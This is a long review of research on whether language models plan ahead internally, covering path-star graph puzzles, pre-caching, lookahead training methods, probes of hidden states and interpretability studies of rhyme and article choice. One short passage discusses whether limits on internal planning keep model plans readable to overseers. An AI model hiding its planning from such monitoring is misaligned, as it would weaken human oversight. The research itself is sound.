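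The disagreement matters most for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to explain a twist using the events before it, just as it looks up the next node, but never learn to set it up in advance. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Frydenlund expects the failure mainly in tasks where a model must rebuild a graph from shuffled pieces. Ordinary text also contains lookahead problems of many lengths, some as short as choosing between "a" and "an", which may provide the easy cases the original puzzle lacks.

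### How many steps can a network learn to look ahead?

Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had four nodes. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, started with three-node arms, as in Frydenlund's example. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth, the number of steps from the start to the goal, and asked for only the first node of the path. The models could not write anything before answering, so any lookahead had to happen inside the network.

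The researchers counted a depth as learned if a model clearly beat guessing for at least one number of arms. The larger models were already pretrained, and most received further training, called fine-tuning, on the puzzle:

| Model | Examples of the task | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10,000 | 3 |
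| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | A few in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 7 |

The small transformer solved three-step graphs with up to five arms but failed at four steps, which explains why the earlier experiments found only failures. More layers, more attention heads or a larger hidden state did not raise this limit. In training, the transformer first learned to name any neighbor of the start, which is no more accurate than guessing an arm. Then its accuracy either jumped abruptly to nearly 100% or stayed the same while the network memorized the training graphs. One would expect an abrupt jump if training gives no credit for a partly correct chain.

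The exact limits are uncertain. At five steps, the larger Qwen 3 model succeeded with four or five arms but failed with two, three or ten. GPT-4o succeeded with two, three, five and ten arms but failed with four. The number of steps alone can't explain why both models failed on some graphs but succeeded on wider ones. Luck in individual training runs may have played a part, and GPT-4o had very few training examples.

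A more telling result is that models trained on five-step graphs beat guessing on graphs of up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step graphs never did. So a network can be capable of a computation that it fails to learn when trained only on the correct answers. Five-step graphs are easier to learn from because the network has a shorter chain to find. Once it has found the repeated backward lookup, it can apply that lookup a few more times.

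The errors on deeper graphs fit this account. Models often named a node on the correct arm but too far along it, such as answering 2 instead of 8 in Frydenlund's example. Such answers made up 95% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors. The model had apparently traced the arm back from the goal and stopped too soon, so some of the planning information was present even though the answer was wrong.

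Better supervision raises the limit considerably. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned to look ahead at least 15 steps when their training included shallow graphs as well as deep ones. In *The Depth Ceiling*, models trained to write out the backward path before answering learned to solve 20-step graphs within 20 training updates. When those written steps were gradually removed, the small transformer learned to solve six-step graphs with two arms without writing out the path, twice the depth it had learned without this help.

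Some researchers see these limits as encouraging for safety, because a model that can't plan many steps ahead internally has to write its plan where people can read it. But the limits are a little less reassuring when a model can learn a strategy from easier problems. It may then be able to use that strategy internally on problems that need more lookahead, even if training directly on those problems would not have taught it the strategy.

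### What ordinary text teaches

Path-star graphs are artificial, so results on them can't show how much lookahead a model learns from ordinary text. To study this, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that encourages pre-caching, which is computation a network does at one position specifically for a later prediction.

When a network makes an error at one position, training normally adjusts the computation there and also the computation at earlier positions that fed into it. If *ℓ<sub>j</sub>* is the loss at position *j* and *θ<sub>i</sub>* stands for the weights as the network uses them at position *i*, the full adjustment follows the gradient

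$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The terms with *j* greater than *i* train earlier computation to help later predictions. The researchers deleted these terms. Later positions could still read earlier hidden states, but their errors no longer affected how the model learned to compute those states. Any information there that helped later predictions would be breadcrumbs, a by-product of making the current prediction. The increase in loss compared with ordinary training measures how much pre-caching helps.

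The first test used a synthetic task. At each position *n*, the network receives a random number *x<sub>n</sub>*, which it usually only has to repeat. With probability *p*, it must instead output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The sum is easy if the network computes each sine as its number arrives, but the sine doesn't help it repeat the number. With *p* at 0.3, the ordinary two-layer transformer had a scaled loss of 0.003 and the restricted one had 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network computed the sines in advance even when *p* was 0.01, although it would never need about 90% of them.

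The result was very different for ordinary language. Networks with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on 64-token passages, had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with the terms deleted. The restricted network gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. A third network, which could use only the current token, had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs accounted for about 94% of the benefit of having earlier text. Pre-caching also seemed to make the ordinary network only slightly worse at predicting the next token. Another network, trained solely to predict the next token from the ordinary network's earlier hidden states and the current token, had a loss only 0.02 lower.

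In tests of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the value of pre-caching grew with model size. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, and 64 tokens leave little room for long plans, so the GPT-2 figures probably understate what today's models learn.

A model can look ahead even if it benefits little from pre-caching. To predict 8 in the path-star task, a network has to trace the arm from 7. This helps it predict the next token, so the restricted training would reward it too. The same is true of working out "accountant" in order to choose "an". Pre-caching matters when the network has to start such work before it reaches the token that depends on it. In the path-star task, the training signal from later nodes might have encouraged this early start, but it disappears once the network can look those nodes up, because predictions with almost no loss produce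 almost no gradient.

### Training that makes the future harder to ignore

If lookahead fails because later tokens become too easy, one remedy is to make the network predict some of them early. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this by editing the training text. Its method, TRELAWNEY, copies a piece of text to an earlier point in the sequence and puts it between special markers. In Frydenlund's example, the path 4, 8, 2, 7 could become 4, then a marked preview of 2, then 8, 2, 7. The network has to find 2, which is one step back from the goal, 7, and can then find 8, which is one step back from 2. This divides the hard first step into two easier ones, much as Frydenlund's changes do.

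Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of edited and unedited examples raised its accuracy on graphs with four-node arms from 50% to 100% with two arms, from 20% to 100% with five and from 5% to 100% with twenty. The model wrote no preview when it answered, so the edited text had taught it to look ahead internally. With two nine-node arms, it stayed at 50% when it answered directly but reached 91% when it wrote its own preview first. A 3-billion-parameter model solved the nine-node graphs directly after the same training. With ordinary training, the larger model solved the four-node graphs with two and five arms, so size and pretraining can be enough for the easiest cases.

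The method also helped with a standard graph algorithm, raising accuracy on the largest problems from 27% to 48%, or 51% with a preview. Its results on children's stories were less impressive. When the user specified a future sentence, GPT-4 preferred the method's stories about 77% of the time over those of a model given the goal through examples in its prompt. Without a specified goal, GPT-4 preferred them over an ordinarily trained model's stories only 40% of the time. The training made the model better at reaching a goal someone else chose, but there was no sign that it planned better stories by itself.

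In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) change the network's computation as well as its training. Before writing a token, the network feeds its final hidden state back in as though it were another token, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Training teaches the network to predict the next token from the first of these hidden states, the token after that from the second, and so on. Each state can also draw on those before and after it, so the network can use its guess about a later token to correct its guess about the next one before writing it.

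This method suits sudoku, where a blank cell might seem to allow 1 or 3 until one notices that another cell in the row can only be 3. With a two-layer transformer, the method raised accuracy from 78% to 93.5% on 4×4 puzzles and from 12.5% to 35.5% on 9×9 puzzles. On questions about which of two nodes a path leads to, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 91.8%. The gain on mazes, from 18.5% to 21.5%, is about six of the 200 test mazes and could easily be noise.

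Some of the improvement comes from extra computation, since the network runs many more times before answering. But adding the same number of dummy tokens, which also adds computation, reached only 86% on the small sudokus and did not help on the large ones. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers reached 80% on the small ones. Training the intermediate states to predict future tokens therefore seems to help beyond the extra computation. However, the method did not transfer well to existing language models. Adding it while fine-tuning two models with up to 1 billion parameters gave mixed results on math and logic problems, roughly equal to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

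### When retraining is the only thing that helps

Models that fail on path-star graphs pick an arm at random and then follow it reliably, so in Frydenlund's example such a model gives each of the three complete paths a probability of about one third. Even a decoding rule that compared whole sequences could not identify the correct path from these probabilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no procedure applied after training can repair the fault. That is slightly too strong, because a program could make the model write out every arm and keep the one that ends at the goal, 7. But the program would then be checking the arms against the goal, which the model never did. Changes to the training data, by contrast, can produce a model that chooses correctly by itself, which suggests that the first model lacked the information it needed to choose.

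The inference is less safe for large pretrained models, because retraining can also bring out an ability that a model already has. Xu and colleagues scored models on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect accuracy). On four-step graphs with two arms, GPT-4o scored 0.22 with instructions alone, 0.60 with a few solved examples in its prompt and 1.00 after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so GPT-4o must already have had much of the ability, and fine-tuning probably strengthened it more than created it. Improvement after retraining is good evidence of missing information only if better prompts and better decoding have already failed.

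## How far ahead can future output be read from a model's hidden states?

A network that has worked out part of what it will write later should carry that information in its hidden states, where a probe may be able to find it. Researchers have probed for targets as small as the token after next and as large as whether a programming agent's code will eventually work. Their estimates of how far ahead they can read range from less than one line of written reasoning to dozens of agent steps.

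### The next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The paper tests whether the hidden state at "in", taken from a single layer, contains "York" and "City" as well as "New".

One of their methods was an ordinary linear probe. Another transplanted the hidden state into a second run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt and let the remaining layers process it. The best version of this second method used a prompt of ten artificial tokens, which the researchers tuned until the second run reproduced the original continuation as closely as possible. With hidden states from the middle layers, it correctly predicted the token after next ("York" in the example) about 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for linear probes and 20% for a baseline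 that used only word-pair frequencies.

For names made of several tokens, the transplant method's accuracy was 44% for the token after next, 42% for the one after that and 37% one token further on. Accuracy may have fallen this slowly partly because the researchers supplied the true tokens in between, which the linear probes did not get. The second run already had "New" when it had to produce "York", and "New York" when it had to produce "City". A model given "New York" has a fair chance of guessing "City" even without information about where Madison Square Garden is.

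The researchers also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text. Accuracy for the token after next rose from 26% where the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Much of the future text readable from a single hidden state may therefore be phrases that are nearly fixed once they have begun.

On ordinary text, future tokens can be read from hidden states only a few tokens ahead. *Where's the Plan?* trained linear probes on three models' hidden states for passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. A guess counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes were no longer clearly better than a list of the most common tokens at any layer of any model.

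*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which the later steps matter more. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, the model has to turn one arrangement of colored blocks into another by picking up and stacking one block at a time. The researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, which then solved 61% and 63% of the hardest puzzles, which have six blocks and six steps. They trained probes to predict the color that would fill the blank in each later step. From the hidden states at the first step, a probe predicted the color in the sixth step correctly 51% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random guess among six colors. Accuracy rose as the model got closer to the step being predicted.

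These figures come from 400 puzzles the model solved, of which only 80 were available for testing. With so few, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 62%. Results might also be quite different on puzzles the model failed. The last step of a plan has to put a block where the goal requires, and the goal is in the prompt, so a probe can rule out many colors from the goal alone.

### Properties of a whole response

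Predicting a response's exact words is hard. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, instead tried to predict properties of the whole response. They recorded a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, generated its full response by greedy decoding, labeled the response, and trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the label from the hidden states. They tested eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them base models (trained only to predict text) and four tuned for chat.

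The two structural labels were the length of a chat response and the number of steps in a math solution. The two content labels were which of four animals would appear in a story and which option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning. The last two labels were whether that choice would be correct and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts. The researchers dropped responses that revealed the animal or the chosen option at the very start.

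The probes' predictions of response length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values for the chat models and more weakly for the base models. The other four probes beat random guessing in both kinds of model. Probes trained on one dataset worked on another, though less well, and larger models in the same family gave better results. But when the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their coming response, the base models' answers had almost no correlation with the real length, and most of the chat models did only slightly better.

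A probe could make some of these predictions without reading a plan, although they seem to reach much further ahead than a few tokens. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for the capital of Texas. The hidden states have to represent the question, so a probe can learn which kinds of question get long answers. It can also learn that hard questions tend to get wrong answers, or that text about a walk in the woods tends to mention a squirrel. Comparing the animal, option and correctness probes with random guessing can't rule this out. A better baseline would be a predictor given only the text of the prompt, without the model's hidden states.

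*LARFT* (2026), which studies how well models follow length instructions, has a similar problem. Its probe reads the hidden state at the first generated token and begins to predict the final length at around layer 10. The paper interprets a high correlation there as a sign that the model has settled on a length in advance. But if the prompt asks for 200 words, a probe can estimate the length well from the request alone.

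To get more training data, Dong and colleagues also cut responses off several tokens before the revealing word, such as the animal's name, and added the hidden states from those points. The scores therefore mix what one can read before the model starts writing with what one can read partway through a response.

Dong and colleagues also found that the probes' accuracy started high, dropped in the middle of a response and rose again toward the end. They suggest that the model begins with an outline, concentrates on local wording and then converges on the planned content. The extra examples may also help to explain this pattern. If many of the cuts fell shortly before the revealing word, the probes were trained mostly on the beginnings and ends of responses, and they would do worst in the middle whatever the model was doing.

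### The answer to a problem

An answer that takes several steps to compute is a stricter test, because a probe can't get it from the general character of the question. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *The Depth Ceiling*) ran such tests throughout a model's chain of thought. Their probe, Tele-Lens, squeezes a hidden state *h* through a bottleneck of 256 numbers and then feeds the result to the model's own output matrix *L*, which normally turns the last hidden state into token scores:

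$$\tilde{h}=\mathrm{GeLU}\big((h+e_\delta)A\big)B,\qquad P=\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{h}L).$$

Training adjusts the matrices *A* and *B* but not *L*. GeLU is a nonlinear function, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The vector *e<sub>δ</sub>* specifies how many tokens ahead the probe predicts. One version of the probe omits this vector and predicts the final answer, and another predicts the total length of the reasoning as a single number.

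The researchers used 12 tasks, with up to 4,000 training problems for each. Three were algorithmic puzzles, five tested math or logic, and four tested knowledge or reading. They rewrote the math problems as multiple-choice questions so that every answer corresponded to a single token. Their two main models were Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 model's reasoning was about a tenth as long, and they treat its horizon as an upper bound because it had been trained on the tasks and reasoned more decisively.

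In the parity task, where the model counts in writing whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, the probe tries to predict the final answer after each digit:

| Point in the written count | Probability of the right answer, trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits left | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| One digit left | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| All digits counted | 0.97 | 0.94 |

With one digit left, the model only has to check that digit, which is in the prompt, and update its count. The probe finds no sign that it has done so. The probe succeeds one digit later, so its design probably doesn't explain the failure. However, miscounting a single digit flips the parity, so the probe couldn't distinguish a model with an approximate count from one with no count.

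The same thing happened on a puzzle called Cycle. The prompt lists arrows between points, which form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and the model has to work out whether two given points are in the same loop. The answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probe often did well above chance within the first few tokens of the reasoning. But on almost every task, its early guess was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to respond without reasoning, and reasoning usually improved accuracy much further. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of reasoning the network has already done.

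The probe's early predictions are reliable enough to be useful. In one experiment, the researchers checked the probe after five tokens of reasoning and made the model answer immediately if the probe's confidence passed a strict threshold. Qwen3-32B skipped the rest of its reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions and 12% of the general-knowledge questions, but never on parity. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points, partly because the threshold was so strict that the model skipped reasoning on fewer than 3% of problems overall.

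The probes could predict upcoming tokens slightly further ahead on some tasks than on others. For the trained model's next two tokens, their top five guesses included the right token more than half the time. Accuracy declined for later tokens, especially on knowledge questions, but less on parity and Cycle, where the written reasoning repeats a pattern. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B on every task.

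On most tasks, the reasoning length that the probes predicted had an unstable and often weak relation to the real length. The predictions were very good on parity and on a puzzle about finding the largest sum in a list of numbers, but these successes are misleading. In both puzzles, the model works through the list item by item, so a longer list leads to longer reasoning. A probe only has to detect the length of the list, which the model has already read. The probe did poorly on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are and not on the number of arrows.

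This gives some reason to doubt the strong length correlations that Dong and colleagues found, since longer math problems may tend to need more steps. But the responses were so different that the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Dong and colleagues discarded responses of more than 1,000 tokens and solutions of more than eight steps, while Qwen3-32B's reasoning averaged over 7,000 tokens. It is much easier to predict whether a solution will take three steps or six than how many times a model will go back and check its work.

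### Measuring shared information without a probe

A probe's score depends partly on the probe itself and on how hard the target is to predict. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this by measuring mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *A* and *B* are two such quantities,

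$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

If *A* and *B* are independent, every logarithm is zero, so the total is zero. If each has two equally likely values and they always match, the total is log 2, or one bit, because knowing one removes all uncertainty about the other.

Raw hidden states contain far too many numbers for this calculation, so the researchers compressed them first. They trained a network to replace each group of hidden states with one code from a fixed list and to reconstruct the originals from that code as well as possible. One set of codes summarized the prompt's hidden states from every layer except the last. Another summarized the last layer's hidden state at each later token, which determines what the model writes next. The researchers calculated the probabilities for the formula by counting how often each pair of codes occurred together. They then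 divided each result by the largest one in the same experiment, so the results show how shared information changes with distance but can't be compared between tasks.

In small models trained from scratch, the shared information on sentences from an artificial grammar dropped to about one fifth of its initial value by the tenth generated token. A larger model showed the same rapid decline.

The decline disappeared on a path-finding task much like the path-star one, with paths of four or six nodes and the same start and goal every time. On the four-node paths, the computation at the prompt shared more information with the second of the two middle nodes than with the first, although the model writes the first one earlier. The second is next to the goal, so finding it takes a single backward lookup. This fits the path-star experiments, where the nodes near the goal were the easiest to learn.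 On the six-node paths, the shared information also stayed relatively high for the later nodes.

Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no middle nodes in common. For problems that the model solved, the researchers compared how much the prompt computation revealed about the correct path that the model did not take and about the decoy. A ratio above one means more information about the unused correct path:

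| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The models therefore distinguished a correct route from a dead end even when they didn't use the correct route, though they did so much more clearly on short paths than on long ones. Training on several future tokens at once had no consistent effect across the experiments. The 60% accuracy on long paths is hard to interpret because two of the three main routes in each graph are correct, so a model could often reach the goal by luck.

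*Before the Choice* (2026) lists three reasons why a hidden state might reveal options that a model did not choose: the state may encode the relations in the environment (here, the graph's connections), the network may have computed where those connections lead, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer from its input. More than one of these may be true. A bare list of connections should not favor a correct path over a decoy, so the high ratio on short paths suggests that something had computed which routes reach the goal. The compressing network might have done part of that computation, but this is less likely than with a probe because the researchers trained it to reconstruct hidden states, not to find paths.

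The results on distance are less clear. Attention heads carry information from earlier hidden states into every later one, so earlier and later states will both contain facts about the prompt, such as which graph it describes, even without any planning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use their measure for comparisons within a task and don't treat it as a direct measure of planning. But general facts about the prompt can't easily explain why the second middle node shared more information than the first, so this difference is the best evidence of lookahead in these measurements.

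### The outcome of edits that an agent hasn't made

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running tests over many steps. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports the longest horizon in this research. It draws on 22,714 recorded attempts by two such agents at 1,231 tasks from real projects, and half of the attempts took at least 52 steps.

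After every edit, the researchers checked whether the code parsed or compiled, whether it passed all the tests for the task, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether any test that used to pass now failed. They trained linear probes to predict each of these results from the agent's hidden states, and tested each probe only on tasks that weren't used to train it.

They scored the probes by AUC. For a correctness probe, this is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case where the code works higher than a randomly chosen case where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the current code, the correctness probe reached 0.83 with one model, Qwen3.6, and 0.73 with the other, Laguna. Probes trained on shuffled labels, the control that Barez and colleagues recommend, scored 0.50.

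The researchers then trained separate probes to predict whether the code would work a given number of steps later. For Laguna, the approximate results on the two collections of tasks were:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues describe this as a programming horizon of roughly 25 steps. The signal levels off at step 25 rather than vanishing, and on one collection the probe still did clearly better than chance at 50 steps. An AUC of 0.55 is a faint signal, since it means the probe ranks a pair of cases correctly 55 times out of 100.

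Much of this apparent foresight may come from detecting whether the current code works. Each label applied until the next edit, and the median attempt contained only two edits. If an agent makes its last change at step 20, the code is the same at step 45, so a probe that only detects whether the code works at step 20 will also appear to predict whether it works at step 45. An intervening edit becomes more likely as the gap grows, so the probe's accuracy would decline gradually even if the hidden states contained nothing about future edits.

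The plateau has an equally ordinary explanation. Some tasks are easier than others, and a probe that can tell easy tasks from hard ones will do a little better than chance at any distance. A stricter test would include only cases in which code that fails at the time of prediction works at the predicted time, or the reverse. Silva and colleagues caution that their probes show what the hidden states represent, not whether the agent uses that information when it acts.

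### Why the horizons differ

On parity, how far ahead a probe can read the output of Xu and colleagues' trained model depends on what the probe predicts. It can predict upcoming words several tokens ahead because the count follows a pattern, and it can predict the total length of the reasoning from the start because that depends on the length of the list. It cannot predict the answer until the model has counted the last digit. The same model can therefore look far-sighted or short-sighted on the same problem.

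Part of the decline in exact-token accuracy with distance comes from chance. In the invented accountant sentence, "accountant" has a probability of 0.36 at the word "is", more than any other noun. If the model samples its output, a perfect probe that must name the noun at that point would choose "accountant" and be right only 36% of the time, even if the hidden state contained the exact probability of every ending. Each additional token adds more such uncertainty. Poor accuracy at eight tokens is therefore weak evidence of short-sightedness unless one knows how predictable the eighth token was. Researchers could estimate this by generating many continuations from the same point. Dong and colleagues propose a similar approach for whole responses, training probes on the range of outcomes over repeated samples.

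This uncertainty affects coarse properties of the output less. A hundred continuations of the same prompt may all use different words and still be about the same length, or all contain the same mistake. Such properties can therefore be read from hidden states further ahead, but they are also easier to guess from the prompt, so the studies with the longest horizons provide some of the weakest evidence of planning.

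Computed answers avoid both problems because the prompt determines the answer but doesn't display it. Yet parity and path-finding gave opposite results. The most likely reason is that a path-finding model can't reliably choose its first node without tracing some of the later ones, whereas a model that counts in writing doesn't need the final answer until the last word. Its training rewarded a correct final answer, which it could reach by writing down one count after another. The parity computation may also be too long to do internally, since the models did little better than chance when they had to answer without writing anything. The paths had at most six nodes, but accuracy was already lower at that length.

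The parity result is good evidence that a model doesn't work out an answer long before its words depend on it, but much weaker evidence about text in which an early word depends on a later one, such as "an" before "accountant" or a clue in the first chapter of a detective story. Who wrote the text already in the context may also matter, since Yan and colleagues find that the foresight that can be read from hidden states differs between human-written prompts and a model's own output. There is less evidence about stories. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not establish how far ahead one can decode events, as opposed to tokens or answers, while a model is making up a story as it goes.

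## Do those internal signals steer what the model writes?

A probe can predict later text from information that the model never uses. Dong and colleagues used a probe to predict, from the end of a prompt, which animal a story would mention. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model itself used the information behind those predictions.

The researchers gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe at the last token of the prompt again predicted the animal fairly well in Llama-3 8B, one of the models from the original experiment. They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the hidden states at the last token, in every layer, from the second run into the first. If those states determined the animal, a prompt that had produced a fox should now produce the other prompt's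 animal. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model, and usually the animal didn't change.

The swap affected only one position, so the model could still read the first sentence of the story and infer an animal from it. The test therefore shows only that the states the probe had read seldom determined which animal the model wrote. It doesn't rule out that the network represented an animal elsewhere. Hanna and Ameisen add that these sentences required little planning, since the words "a small, curious" can come before almost any animal.

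Their definition of latent planning requires both forward and backward planning. To test for forward planning, one changes the representation of a later word and checks whether that word changes in the output. To test for backward planning, one has to examine the words in between.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known example of both is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have done this by writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end.

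To find out, the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the computation in some of the model's components using a very large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "rabbit". Researchers can trace which features activate others, then suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and see how the output changes.

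Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed along with its ending, because the "rabbit" features had been activating other features that lead to comparisons such as "like a". In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green" at one position at a time. This affected the last word only when done at the line break.

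They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads naturally to the new word.

Injecting a signal shows that the model can write toward a word that researchers supply. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that the model writes toward words it has chosen itself, because it produced that signal unaided. It is less clear how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed such features in the other poems or because the model didn't always plan. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for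 about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen applied similar tools to five openly available Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The accountant sentence comes from a set of 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 105 call for "an". Every model chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but this takes no planning, since "a" is much the more common article. The nouns that need "an" separated the models:

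| Model size | Choice of article when the noun needs "an" | Planning features active when the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always "a" | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes "an", more often in the larger model | Notably fewer than when the choice is right |
| 14 billion | "An" more than 80% of the time | Nearly as many as when the choice is right |

A planning feature here is one active at the word "is" that relates to the upcoming noun, either because it raises that noun's probability or because the noun appears in at least half of the texts that most activate the feature. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that raise the probability of "an".

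A second task used sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number. The two smallest models failed whenever the answer was "is", and the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance. Yet all of them could do the subtraction. When given the wrong verb, they still wrote the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog". Because the number comes after the verb, a model may not compute it until it has to write it, so these failures don't show that the models knew the number and ignored it when they chose the verb.

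Interventions on the article task provide better evidence. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting its planning features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the same features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying an inactive feature by five leaves it at zero, so this works only if some of the planning features were already active. A model about to write "a accountant" must therefore have had a signal related to the noun in its hidden state, but one too weak to overcome its tendency to write "a".

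As a control, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the same number of randomly chosen active features, and the correct article became no more likely. Setting random features to zero did sometimes reduce accuracy, so amplification gives slightly clearer evidence than removal. Amplifying the planning features also had almost no effect when the noun needed "a". If amplification pushed the model toward "an" regardless of the noun, the model should have done worse in those cases.

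Most of the influence of planning features, such as the one for "accountant", must pass through later features, such as the ones that promote "an", rather than directly raising the score of "an". When the researchers amplified the planning features while holding every other feature fixed, the effect became much weaker, and amplification did harm as often as good.

Even so, the random control can't show whether the features represent "accountant" or office jobs in general, because most features chosen at random probably have nothing to do with nouns. A stricter control would amplify the features for a different noun, such as "bookkeeper", and check whether "a" becomes more likely.

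A small experiment with only ten Chinese sentences suggests that the content of an internal signal affects what the model writes, as does the signal's strength. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the right measure word depends on the noun. The researchers suppressed the noun features in one sentence and inserted those from another. The measure word changed to fit the inserted noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

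"Present but too weak" is thus a fair but incomplete description of the mid-sized models' mistakes. Fewer planning features were active when these models failed, so some of the information was missing and the rest was too weak. Hanna and Ameisen mention that the links from the noun to the article may also have been underdeveloped, but they did not test this. The two smallest models had little planning information to amplify, so it was more likely absent than too weak, although the transcoders could have overlooked some features.

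### Longer lead-ups

Choosing an article requires looking only one word ahead. To test for longer-range planning, the researchers generated 985 opening lines of couplets on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it mostly improvised, which Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to avoid, and wrote most of the line with little planning. Near the end, features that respond to the last few words of a line of verse became active and caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

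The sound stored at the end of the first line affects how the second line ends. When the researchers suppressed it and inserted the sound from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the line written under this intervention and the line the model had written normally, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish both with the intervention still in place. If the new line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily there, but it did no better than with the original line. The intervention had changed the words in the middle, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling does, but the changes did not make the line fit the new rhyme any better.

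In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word was active slightly early, such as a "night" feature before the phrase "in the night". The researchers strengthened such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one story, a girl who "saw a cat and started to follow it" now "saw a cat in the night". They counted a continuation as a success if it contained the word, made sense up to that point and had changed to accommodate the word. Even the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded only 10% of the time, and it prepared phrases of only a few words.

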